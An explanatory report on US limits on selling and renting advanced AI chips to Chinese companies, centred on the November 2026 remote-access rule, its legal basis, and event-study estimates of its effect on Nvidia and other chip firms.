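# How US limits on AI chips and rented computing power affect chip firms and Chinese AI

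## The rules on selling AI chips and renting out computing power

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. Since 19 November 2026 it has also restricted renting them time on the same chips in data centres outside China, the obvious substitute for buying. An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 and H200 or its newer B200 and B300. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD are American firms that design chips and have other companies make them, mainly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). The chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that supplies data as fast as the processor needs it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. China's leading designer of AI chips is Huawei, with its Ascend series.

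Many companies that depend on AI chips don't own any. Cloud providers and specialist operators buy the chips by the thousand, install them in data centres and rent them out. Customers send programs and data over a network and get results back, while the chips stay where they are. Using chips in someone else's data centre, usually by renting them, is called remote access.

Customers pay for compute, meaning computing power for AI, which people count in chips or operations per second. Developers need it to run preliminary experiments, train a model and then serve it to users. A government that wants to hold back a rival's AI has good reason to start with compute, because servers must be physically shipped across a border, while research ideas can be emailed. The US government's stated concern is military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*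 (2026), the text of the November rule, lists weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the ways a rival could use models trained on American technology.

### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, works mostly through export licences, which are permissions for particular sales. It presumes that it will refuse applications for some destinations and judges others on their merits. It also keeps the Entity List, a trade blacklist whose members can receive controlled US goods only under licence. US rules also cover many goods that foreign factories make with American technology, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan can need an American licence to go to Shanghai.

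The Bureau of Industry and Security released the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, computers that contain them and the equipment used to make the chips (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The Bureau has since said that the controls aim to limit China's ability to buy or manufacture advanced chips.

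The 2022 rules restricted chips based on their processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with slower connections but nearly the same processing power. On 17 October 2023 the Bureau closed this loophole. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes the main change as replacing connection speed with performance density, roughly the computing power per unit of chip area. The same package extended licensing to 43 countries, to cover chips sent to China through third parties, and added 13 organisations to the Entity List. It also required a licence for chips sent anywhere in the world "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, and the words "for an entity" became central to a legal argument three years later.

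In its next big rule, in December 2024, the Bureau placed export controls on high-bandwidth memory and widened its jurisdiction over foreign-made chipmaking equipment. Friedman and O'Casey (2024), in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, count 140 additions to the Entity List in the same package, aimed at advanced chip production. Chinese designers need high-bandwidth memory to make a usable AI chip, even if they have a good processor, so the rule affects Huawei more than Nvidia.

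In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the most ambitious rule of the series, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced AI chips worldwide, with easy terms for 18 close allies and quotas for most other countries. It would also have controlled the weights (the learned numbers) of the most advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did. The rule was not formally repealed until November 2026.

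Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the Bureau warned alongside that announcement that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risked breaking US rules. The Bureau also warned suppliers that training models for Chinese companies in data centres was a red flag for prohibited uses in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but this warning did not ban renting out computing power.

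A month earlier, in April 2025, the government had told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia had designed that chip to fit under the 2023 limits. It has about 15% of the H100's processing power by the official measure, but its fast memory suits it to running models. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that in December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the far stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January 2026, put this into law by moving such chips to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must stay below a processing limit and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, and the exporter must meet further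 conditions. The government then granted licences, but Nvidia had stopped H200 shipments to China by November.

The collapse of the Diffusion Rule had left exporters unsure whether the 2023 requirement still covered a Chinese company's subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that it did. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement depends on where the parent company has its headquarters, not where the subsidiary operates. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), legitimate operators of data centres already running such chips could keep using and servicing them until further notice.

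By the summer of 2026, a Chinese company could not buy a B300 in China, and its foreign subsidiary could not buy one abroad without a licence, but either could apparently rent one. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links that gap to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand as importers of advanced AI chips. It reports that as US controls tightened, all four became top importers, ranking far higher than the size of their economies would suggest.

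### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the new rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is dated 15 November 2026, and the text of the rule went on public display the next day. The rule took effect when it was published on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

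Its main provision requires a supplier to get a licence before sending AI chips or servers to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier has "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for companies from restricted countries. The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists two dozen embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A company belongs to a restricted country if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The Bureau decides these licence applications case by case, but it still presumes refusal for most direct sales to Chinese companies.

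Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of chip power in US rules: trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, and the multiplication cancels most of that difference out. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so

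TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in question. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre can provide a Chinese company with 757 H100s and stay under the limit, and the 758th takes it over. The National Law Review article does the same sum for other hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
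| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This is a low limit. Four racks take up only a small part of a modern data centre, and the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Under the H200 policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security set the processing limit for case-by-case sales to China at 21,000 TPP, which just allows the MI325X but excludes the B200.

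An operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings, because the rule adds up compute across "linked" data centres that share work over a network. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that the rule does not clearly settle whether to add together the compute rented to different Chinese customers in one data centre. For example, if a data centre rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies, each has 7.9 million TPP and together they have 15.8 million.

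The provision also applies after chips are delivered. If an operator lawfully bought chips for European customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, the Bureau treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. The rule also covers non-Chinese customers that train models for a Chinese company or supply models to one. A supplier cannot protect itself by not asking about a data centre's customers and their owners. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough of this information, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knew.

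The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips there have never left the country. Under this rule, a Chinese company could therefore still rent computing power in Virginia. The exemption does not extend to data centres that American companies run abroad.

Operators that were already renting out compute above the limit before publication have a 90-day transition. They must hold a licence by 17 February 2027, and a pending application is not enough. The penalty in the text for continuing without a licence is "future export restrictions", meaning trouble getting the next generation of chips.

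The rule exempts computing power used exclusively for a commercial recommender system from the licence requirement, provided the supplier reports the arrangement to the Bureau. Shops and social networks use these systems to rank products and posts for each user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the definition excludes anything that generates new content, so a chatbot or video generator does not qualify. The exemption matters because some of China's biggest technology companies run both recommender and generative systems. Katten found a passage in the rule's introduction that contradicts the exemption by letting operators serving recommender systems continue for 90 days but then requiring a licence.

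A separate provision covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Bureau considers likely routes for diversion. Advanced AI chips going to any of these countries now need a licence, whatever the purpose or quantity, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Under this exception, the exporter must send the Bureau a monthly report giving the product, quantity, TPP, parties and destination, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. The United Arab Emirates has its own licence requirement, with an exception for pre-approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

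The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have their own AI chips made at foreign factories such as TSMC's. US rules presume that an advanced chip leaving a contract manufacturer is a controlled data-centre chip unless someone shows otherwise. The Bureau has now removed some of the ways to show otherwise for designers with ties to China, the five countries and certain others.

### The dispute over legal authority

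For years the Bureau had told companies that renting out computing power was not an export. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which the Bureau reaffirmed in 2014. The Bureau reasoned that the provider ships the user no goods, software or technology, so there is nothing for export law to regulate.

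Congress seemed to agree that regulating rentals would require a new law. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau explicit power over remote access. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau itself had argued for the bill, which has not become law. The Bureau then went ahead under its existing powers. It gets around the old opinion by regulating the chips rather than the service, and by treating a change in who uses them as a transfer. It is unclear whether a court would accept this when a chip has stayed in the same rack under the same owner. The 90-day provision looks weaker still, because the text does not identify which existing prohibition the required licence would lift.

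The Bureau claims that the 2023 words "for an entity" always covered a data centre whose "exclusive or primary" remote user was a Chinese company, meaning one taking more than half of the total compute. It invites companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call the Bureau's claims about earlier deployments contestable, which seems fair because the industry had openly relied on the opposite view.

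The old and new tests cover different arrangements. If a data centre with 2,000 H100s rents 800 of them to a Chinese company, the share is 40%, so the 2023 control does not apply even on the Bureau's reading. The new rule does apply, because 800 H100s come to 12.7 million TPP. If a smaller site with 1,000 H100s rents out 600, the 2023 control applies on the Bureau's reading because the share is 60%, but the new rule does not, because 600 H100s come to only 9.5 million TPP. If the Bureau's reading is right, much of the renting between 2023 and 2026 was already illegal, and the November rule added less than it appears to.

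### Bills before Congress

Congress may tighten the rules before the argument over them is settled. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December 2026 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include three chip bills in the annual defence bill, the last approval they needed for inclusion. The defence bill had not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

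The AI Overwatch Act is the most important of the three. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the version circulating in November would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. If that wording becomes law, a statute will govern remote access to those chips, and the 2009 opinion will matter much less. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking in advanced chips. The Match Act would press allied countries to stop servicing chipmaking equipment in China. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department has kept using its existing powers. On 23 November it added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that is a large Nvidia customer.

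### Counterfactuals and chains of effect

The effect of a restriction is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the restriction and can't be observed. If China's stock of AI chips doubles in the year after a rule, the rule may still have worked, since the stock might otherwise have tripled. The November rule's effect on Nvidia is hard to isolate because the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal on 12 November 2026, four days before the rule went on display, and was back by the 23rd. Estimating that effect requires working out what would have happened during that fortnight with the scandal but without the rule.

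The choice of counterfactual also depends on the question. One can compare the November rule with having no chip controls or with continuing the older ones. The second comparison depends on whether the Bureau already had the authority to stop large rentals and whether it would have tried. The government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so its quotas held back no chips, but for four months companies and investors had to plan as if the quotas would apply.

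Most claims about the rules' effects follow one of three chains of cause and effect. In one, a licence requirement reduces Chinese orders for Nvidia or AMD, which lowers expected profits and then the share price. This doesn't happen if other buyers take the chips at the same price, or if Chinese customers instead rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia that buys the chips. The remote-access rule now puts that rental demand at risk.

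The rules also affect Chinese models by limiting the computing power available to Chinese developers. Developers who can buy or rent fewer chips train smaller models, or train them later. Companies can work around these limits by stockpiling chips before a rule takes effect, buying from Huawei, or learning to do more with less computing power. Some chips are also smuggled into China without the required licence.

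The remaining chain runs from the rules to Chinese chip production and its suppliers, where the rules may work against each other. Limits on Nvidia's sales push Chinese buyers towards Huawei and give it money to improve, an argument Huang made to Congress again on 1 December. Limits on memory and equipment make it harder for Huawei to meet that demand, and foreign equipment makers lose some customers. If Huawei's output grows anyway, it also affects the other two chains, because Chinese developers get more compute and Nvidia would have a smaller market if the controls ever ended.

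## What share prices show

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price depends on what investors expect those profits to be. Prices change within minutes of news, while company accounts take months to show its effects, so share prices are the quickest evidence on whether a chip restriction costs Nvidia or AMD money. But prices also respond to other events on the same day. To separate out the effect of an announcement, economists use an event study, which compares a share's return around the announcement with an estimate of what it would have been otherwise.

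### How an event study works

A researcher starts by measuring how the share normally moves with the market. *The Price of Permission* (2026), a study of companies that became eligible for certain stock indices, uses the standard equation, called the market model:

R(t) = α + β × M(t) + ε(t)

R(t) is the share's return on day t, M(t) is the return of a broad market index, and ε(t) is the part of the share's return that the equation doesn't explain. Alpha (α) is the share's average daily return when the market doesn't move. Beta (β) is the percentage by which the share tends to move when the market moves 1%. The researcher estimates both from trading days well before the news (250 to 30 days before, in that study) so that the news can't distort them.

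Next, the researcher puts the market's actual return on the day of the news into the equation, which gives a predicted return for the share. Subtracting the prediction from what happened leaves the abnormal return:

AR(t) = R(t) − [α + β × M(t)]

Suppose a share has an alpha of zero and a beta of 1.5. If the market falls 1% on the day of a new rule, the model predicts a fall of 1.5%. If the share falls 3.5%, its abnormal return is −2%.

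News can leak early or sink in slowly, so researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days, known as the event window. The sum is the cumulative abnormal return:

CAR = AR(first day) + … + AR(last day)

The last step is to check whether the cumulative abnormal return is larger than normal noise. *Wartime Controls, Political Connections, and the Pricing of Zaibatsu Rents in Japan* (2026) divides the return by its standard deviation, which measures how much it varies by chance. If the news had no effect, this ratio roughly follows a standard normal distribution and falls above 1.96 or below -1.96 only about 5% of the time.

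This test is hard to pass for a single company. If a volatile technology share's unexplained daily moves have a standard deviation of 2%, a one-day abnormal return has to exceed 3.9% in either direction to count as significant. The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of days, so over a 31-day window it is 2% × √31 = 11.1%, and the share would need an abnormal gain or loss of about 22%.

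Averaging over many events makes smaller effects detectable. With 250 independent events, the standard deviation of the average falls to 11.1% ÷ √250 = 0.7%, and an average effect of 1.4% is large enough to detect. But one announcement often affects dozens of companies in the same industry, whose shares move together. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025) corrects for this by increasing the variance in proportion to 1 + (N − 1)ρ, where N is the number of observations and ρ is their average correlation. With 250 events and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is about 13.5. The standard deviation of the average then rises to 2.6%, and the average effect must exceed 5% to be detected.

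Researchers also have to choose how to predict the normal return. *Aspect-Level Obfuscated Sentiment in Thai Financial Disclosures* (2025) tries three ways: the share's average return over the past year, the market model, and a Fama-French model, which adds factors such as company size and profitability. Errors from a poor choice partly cancel out across hundreds of events on different dates, but for one company on one day they can be as large as the effect being measured.

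### Studies of earlier export controls

The most detailed evidence comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024, revised February 2025), Crosignani, Han and colleagues studied American companies whose Chinese customers the Bureau of Industry and Security had put on the Entity List or one of two related lists. Their share-price sample covers 250 events and 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. They used three- and five-factor Fama-French models to estimate each share's normal returns from 150 to 50 trading days before each listing was announced, then tracked abnormal returns from 10 days before the announcement to 20 days after.

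The suppliers' shares lost an average of 2.5% in the 20 days after the announcement, mostly in the first few days. In the ten days before, the average abnormal return was −0.6%, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.5% to 0.3%, so there is little sign that investors expected the listings. The average supplier lost $857 million. Crosignani and colleagues multiply that by 156 to get their headline figure of $130 billion, which combines losses from many announcements over 12 years.

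Losing one customer might not cost a supplier much, but the suppliers also ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, and formed 60% to 68% fewer new ones. Over the next three years they failed to replace these customers at home or in allied countries, and their revenue fell by 8.6%.

The 2.5% figure is not a reliable guide to how the AI-chip rules affect Nvidia. The listings named particular customers, while the chip rules restrict a type of product for a whole country, and the sample ends just as those rules begin. A company also loses less from losing one customer when other buyers are waiting for its chips.

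Liu and colleagues, at Peking University, studied how the share prices of American and Chinese suppliers moved when their customers were added to the Entity List. From ten days before the announcement to ten days after, the American suppliers had an average cumulative abnormal return of −2.93%, and the Chinese suppliers had one of +3.48%. Investors apparently expected Chinese companies to take over some of the Americans' orders. The American figure is close to the New York team's but only weakly confirms it, because both teams found suppliers in the same commercial database and studied many of the same Entity List additions. The Chinese figure is the best evidence that export controls can make some Chinese companies more valuable.

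Chinese chipmakers' shares fell after the US introduced its first broad chip controls in October 2022. DW's *Chinese semiconductor shares tumble after US export controls* (2022) reports that an index of Chinese semiconductor companies fell nearly 6%. Tech Newsday's *New U.S. export restrictions* (2022) reports that in Hong Kong, China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, fell by as much as 5.2% in a morning, Hua Hong by 10% and Shanghai Fudan by 24.6%. This was probably because the rules covered chipmaking equipment as well as chips. A Chinese factory may win customers when Nvidia can't sell to them, but it gains little if it can't buy the machines to serve them.

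The same rules coincided with heavy losses elsewhere. The Taipei Times (2022) reported that the Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, fell more than 9% in two days, and that ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, fell more than 11% in three days. TSMC fell more than 8% in one day, and The Japan Times (2022) put the total loss for the world's chip companies at over $240 billion. These figures are not adjusted for the rest of the market or for other news. AMD, for instance, had warned of weak sales the evening before the rules came out.

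*The Impact of the Semiconductor Exports Bans to China*, an event study by Tsai and Wang, found significantly negative abnormal returns in Taiwan's chip industry when the United States announced bans. Shares in companies that design chips fell clearly further than shares in those that manufacture, package or test them. Tsai and Wang attribute the difference to investors expecting the designers to lose Chinese orders.

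### Nvidia on 16 November 2026

The remote-access rule went on public display on Monday 16 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US stocks close sharply lower on AI jitters ahead of Nvidia results* (2026), Nvidia fell 4.1% that day, the S&P 500 index of large American companies 1.92% and the Philadelphia index 5.3%. The table shows Nvidia's abnormal return, calculated from these figures with alpha set to zero. The betas are illustrative, though Nvidia usually moves more than the S&P 500.

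| Benchmark | Benchmark's return | Beta | Predicted return for Nvidia | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.9% | 1 | −1.9% | −2.2% |
| S&P 500 | −1.9% | 2 | −3.8% | −0.3% |
| Philadelphia index | −5.3% | 1 | −5.3% | +1.2% |
| Philadelphia index | −5.3% | 0.7 | −3.7% | −0.4% |

Nvidia's shares did badly on the first line, but on the third they did better than expected on the day the government restricted the company's sales. None of the four results would pass the 3.9% test above.

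Using a sector index as the benchmark removes whatever affected all chip companies that day, including the rule itself. If the rule lowered Nvidia's share price by 3% and the index by 2.5%, subtracting the index's return (with a beta of 1) would leave −0.5% and hide most of the effect. Nvidia is also in the index, so part of its own fall gets subtracted. The S&P 500 has the same problem to a lesser degree, because Nvidia and other technology companies make up a large share of it.

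One solution is to compare Nvidia with chip companies that the rule doesn't affect. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses companies' calls with investors to divide the 30 members of the Philadelphia index into those affected by the 2019 listing of Huawei or the 2022 controls and a comparison group affected by neither. A study of November 2026 would have to sort the companies again because the remote-access rule affects different sales.

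A better benchmark still wouldn't remove the effect of other news about Nvidia. The company was due to report quarterly results on 17 November, with analysts expecting revenue of $109.1 billion, and some investors prefer not to hold a share through such an announcement. finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Nov. 16* (2026) reports that several analysts had cut their price targets. Trading volume was 119% above its three-month average, but that doesn't show whether investors were reacting to the rule or to other news.

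Reporters disagreed about the cause. NDTV Profit's *AI Trade Cracks* calls the rule the immediate trigger of the sell-off. The market summary in La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 11/16/2026* (2026) attributes Nvidia's fall to the resignation and doesn't mention the rule.

The rule doesn't explain other companies' losses well. If investors were mainly worried about lost sales of AI chips to foreign data centres, Nvidia should have fallen most. But Intel, which mostly sells general-purpose processors that the rule doesn't cover, fell more than 7%, as did Micron, and Dell fell 7.0%. Companies that rent out computing power also fell, CoreWeave by 6.1% and Nebius by 7.6%, although the rule exempts data centres inside the United States. This looks more like investors selling AI shares in general. Nvidia may also have fallen less because it had already fallen so far the week before.

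Asian markets also fell. NDTV Profit reports falls of 6% in Taiwan's main index, 5.7% in TSMC and 9.3% in Foxconn, which assembles servers. The rule could have caused these falls only if the news came out before Taipei's stock exchange closed, at 12:30 a.m. Monday in Washington. The Bureau dated its press release Sunday 15 November, but CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reports that the Commerce Department issued the rule on Monday. If the news came out during Monday in Washington, Taiwanese investors had already finished trading, and their losses were part of the background to Wall Street's fall. If it came out on Sunday, those losses may be part of the rule's effect, and it would be wrong to subtract them when estimating that effect.

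A longer window doesn't settle how much the rule affected share prices. Some of the losses reversed within hours of the close. Asianet Newsable's *AMD, MU, SKHY, AVGO* reports after-hours gains of 2% for AMD, 2.8% for Micron and 3.6% for SK Hynix. By 25 November Nvidia was down about 27% for the month, according to *US-Exportregeln für KI-Chips* (2026). That period includes reports that Nvidia had stopped server deliveries to four Southeast Asian countries because of the rule, and their effect belongs in the estimate. But it also includes the resignation, the results and a warning from the credit-rating agency S&P about how the company is run.

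### When investors see a rule coming

Even a perfectly measured abnormal return would understate the rule's effect if investors had half expected it. Suppose a company is worth N without a rule and W with it, and investors think the rule has probability p. Before the announcement, they will pay

p × W + (1 − p) × N.

When the government announces the rule, the value goes to W. The change is

W − [p × W + (1 − p) × N] = (1 − p) × (W − N),

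so the observed move is only (1 − p) of the full effect. To recover the full effect, divide the abnormal return by 1 − p. With p at 60%, an abnormal fall of 1% implies a full effect of 1% ÷ 0.4 = 2.5%. In dollars, a company worth $100 without the rule and $97.50 with it would trade at $98.50 beforehand and lose the last dollar on the day.

Economists already make this kind of correction for patents. Liu and colleagues use a dataset that values each patent by how the firm's share price reacts when the government grants it, adjusted for how likely the grant already was.

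Investors had plenty of warning about the remote-access rule. In July 2025, Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* described a draft rule that would have restricted chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported a draft on remote access itself, which the Commerce Department might show to industry groups as early as September. A National Law Review article called the final rule "long-awaited". But Tom's Hardware also reported a lawyer's view that the department had no power to regulate remote access, which would have given investors a reason to doubt that the rule would appear.

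Nobody recorded what probability investors had in mind, and the estimate of the full effect is very sensitive to it. A 1% abnormal fall implies a full effect of 1.25% if p was 20%, and of 10% if p was 90%. The division also magnifies any error in the abnormal return. If p was 60%, the −2.2% in the first line of the table becomes −5.5%, and the +1.2% in the third becomes +3%.

The scandal makes this worse, because it probably changed p. CBS News reports that Huang's exit heightened concern about China renting Nvidia's chips in Southeast Asia. finanzen.at's *Neue US-Hürden für KI-Chips* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, a few days before the rule came out, that the Commerce Department had been holding up tougher controls. An investor who followed this news might well have expected a rule and sold before 16 November. If so, the losses after the resignation include part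 of the rule's effect, and a researcher who excludes those days to remove the effect of the scandal also removes that part.

The formula also assumes that investors are sure a rule will survive once the government has published it. They may not be, given the doubts about the Bureau's legal authority. If they put the probability of survival at q, the observed move is (q − p) of the full effect. With p at 60% and q at 90%, a 1% fall implies a full effect of 3.3%. The content of a rule can also surprise investors. If they expect a harsh rule and get a milder one, the share price may rise on the day the government tightens controls.

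Share prices can react to a rule before it is issued, as ASML's did in 2024. Its shares fell more than 10% in one July session, when Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration was considering a rule to stop foreign companies from selling China equipment made with American technology (Taipei Times, 2024). ASML had published its quarterly results that morning, so not all of the fall was due to the report. When the equipment rule arrived in December, it exempted exports from the Netherlands. An event study of ASML dated to December would miss the July fall.

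### DeepSeek, the H20 and the H200

Share-price moves on three other days help show how large November's was. The table gives Nvidia's return, the return of a broad American index (Morningstar's for January 2025, the S&P 500 for the rest) and the abnormal return assuming a beta of 1 or 2.

| Day | News | Nvidia | Market | Abnormal, beta 1 | Abnormal, beta 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 model | −17% | −1.5% | −15.5% | −14% |
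| 16 April 2025 | H20 licence requirement | −6.9% | −2.2% | −4.7% | −2.5% |
| 8 December 2025 | H200 sales allowed | +1.7% | −0.3% | +2.0% | +2.3% |
| 16 November 2026 | Remote-access rule | −4.1% | −1.9% | −2.2% | −0.3% |

The biggest of these moves was a reaction to R1, a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, rather than to a new restriction. R1 came close to the best American models, apparently with far less computing power. Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion of market value in a day (Fortune, 2025). The broad market index closed only 1.45% lower, according to *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025), so Nvidia's abnormal return was very large on any reasonable beta. DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier, on 20 January, so a researcher who used a three-day window around the release date would have missed the fall.

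After the market closed on 15 April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and that this would cost it up to $5.5 billion in write-downs. This is the clearest case of a restriction lowering the share price, because the news concerned Nvidia directly and included an estimate of the loss. But the market was already in turmoil over President Trump's tariffs, and the S&P 500 had risen 9.5% in a single day the week before. A researcher who estimates normal price swings from calmer months would overstate how unusual Nvidia's fall was.

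Nvidia's shares rose only 1.7% as reports emerged in December 2025 that the US would allow H200 sales to China, and they slipped slightly the next day. Investors may have expected the decision, or doubted that Beijing would let its companies buy many American chips, and the US government was to take a quarter of the revenue. Nvidia had also already stopped including China in its forecasts. After a November 2025 report that Washington would block the B30A, another chip designed for China, the shares slipped less than 1% overnight. A spokesperson said the company had no share of China's market for data-centre chips and left it out of its guidance, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s China Nightmare Isn’t Over Yet*. Because investors were not counting on those sales, blocking them could do little to lower the share price.

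### Profits and computing power

A share price is an estimate of profits over many years, discounted because money later is worth less than money now. Nvidia closed at $156.14 on 16 November and has roughly 24 billion shares, so it is worth about $3.7 trillion and a 1% fall is $37 billion. At a discount rate of 10%, that equals losing $3.7 billion of profit every year forever, or a much larger amount each year for only a few years. The size of the fall doesn't show which of these investors expect, or how much of it comes from lost Chinese sales, the cost of extra paperwork or the risk of Chinese retaliation.

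Investors can also be wrong. Nine months after its shares fell over DeepSeek, Nvidia became the first company worth more than $5 trillion. Other good news may have outweighed the damage, but the fear that cheaper models would ruin demand for its chips had not come true.

Share prices are much less informative about AI, because a rule's effect on Nvidia's profits can differ from its effect on Chinese computing power. Suppose Nvidia had planned to sell 10,000 B300s to a data centre in Malaysia that rents to a Chinese developer, and the new rule stops the sale. If an American cloud company buys the same chips at the same price, Nvidia loses nothing and its share price shouldn't move, but the Chinese developer loses access to 10,000 chips. If instead no other buyer appears, and the developer gets equivalent chips from Huawei or smugglers, Nvidia's shares fall but China's AI is no worse off. Anyone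 who takes a large fall as a sign that a rule is working, or a small one as a sign that it's harmless, is assuming that Nvidia can't find other buyers and the developer can't find other chips.

Nvidia's share price in January 2025 reflected investors' estimates of how much computing power the world would buy from the company, so it doesn't measure how good R1 was. The news about R1 was good for some other companies. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that American companies with the most exposure to generative AI had an average cumulative abnormal return 1.2% higher than those with the least, which fits the idea that free models would make AI cheaper to adopt.

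Critics of the New York Fed study dispute what the losses it found mean for policy. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, one of the study's four economists, accepts that controls cost American companies sales but argues that the relevant measure is their position relative to foreign competitors. It says the greater danger is that foreign companies fill the gap and help China develop substitutes that later displace American products around the world. Nvidia's share price already reflects some of the effect on its competitive position, since investors who expected controls to protect it from a future Chinese rival would pay more for its shares. The price mostly leaves out the benefit to national security, because shareholders don't get paid for it.

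## What company accounts and licence records show

A company's accounts record what it has already sold, while its share price reflects guesses about future profits. American law requires listed companies to report their revenue, costs and main risks every quarter, so Nvidia's filings give the best figures for its direct sales to China. The November 2026 rule restricts its sales to foreign data centres that rent to Chinese companies, and the filings contain much less about those.

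### The H20 charge

Nellis and Freifeld report in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that Nvidia expected $5.5 billion in charges from the April 2025 licence requirement for the H20 chip. A company records such a charge when it judges that goods it owns or has promised to buy are worth less than it paid or agreed to pay.

Nvidia finally booked a charge of $4.5 billion, as it confirms in its report for the quarter to 26 July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). It had found other uses for some of the materials. Revenue in the quarter of the charge was $44.1 billion, so the charge took about 10 percentage points off Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products. According to Nvidia, the margin was 60.8% that quarter and 75.0% a year later.

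The lost sales were larger than the charge. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion. It estimated that it would lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter.

Adding the charge to the lost sales would count the charge twice. If a chip costs $40 to make and would have sold for $100, selling it brings a profit of $60 and writing it off brings a loss of $40. The difference is $100, which is the lost revenue. If Nvidia hasn't yet made the chip or ordered the parts, it loses only the $60 of profit.

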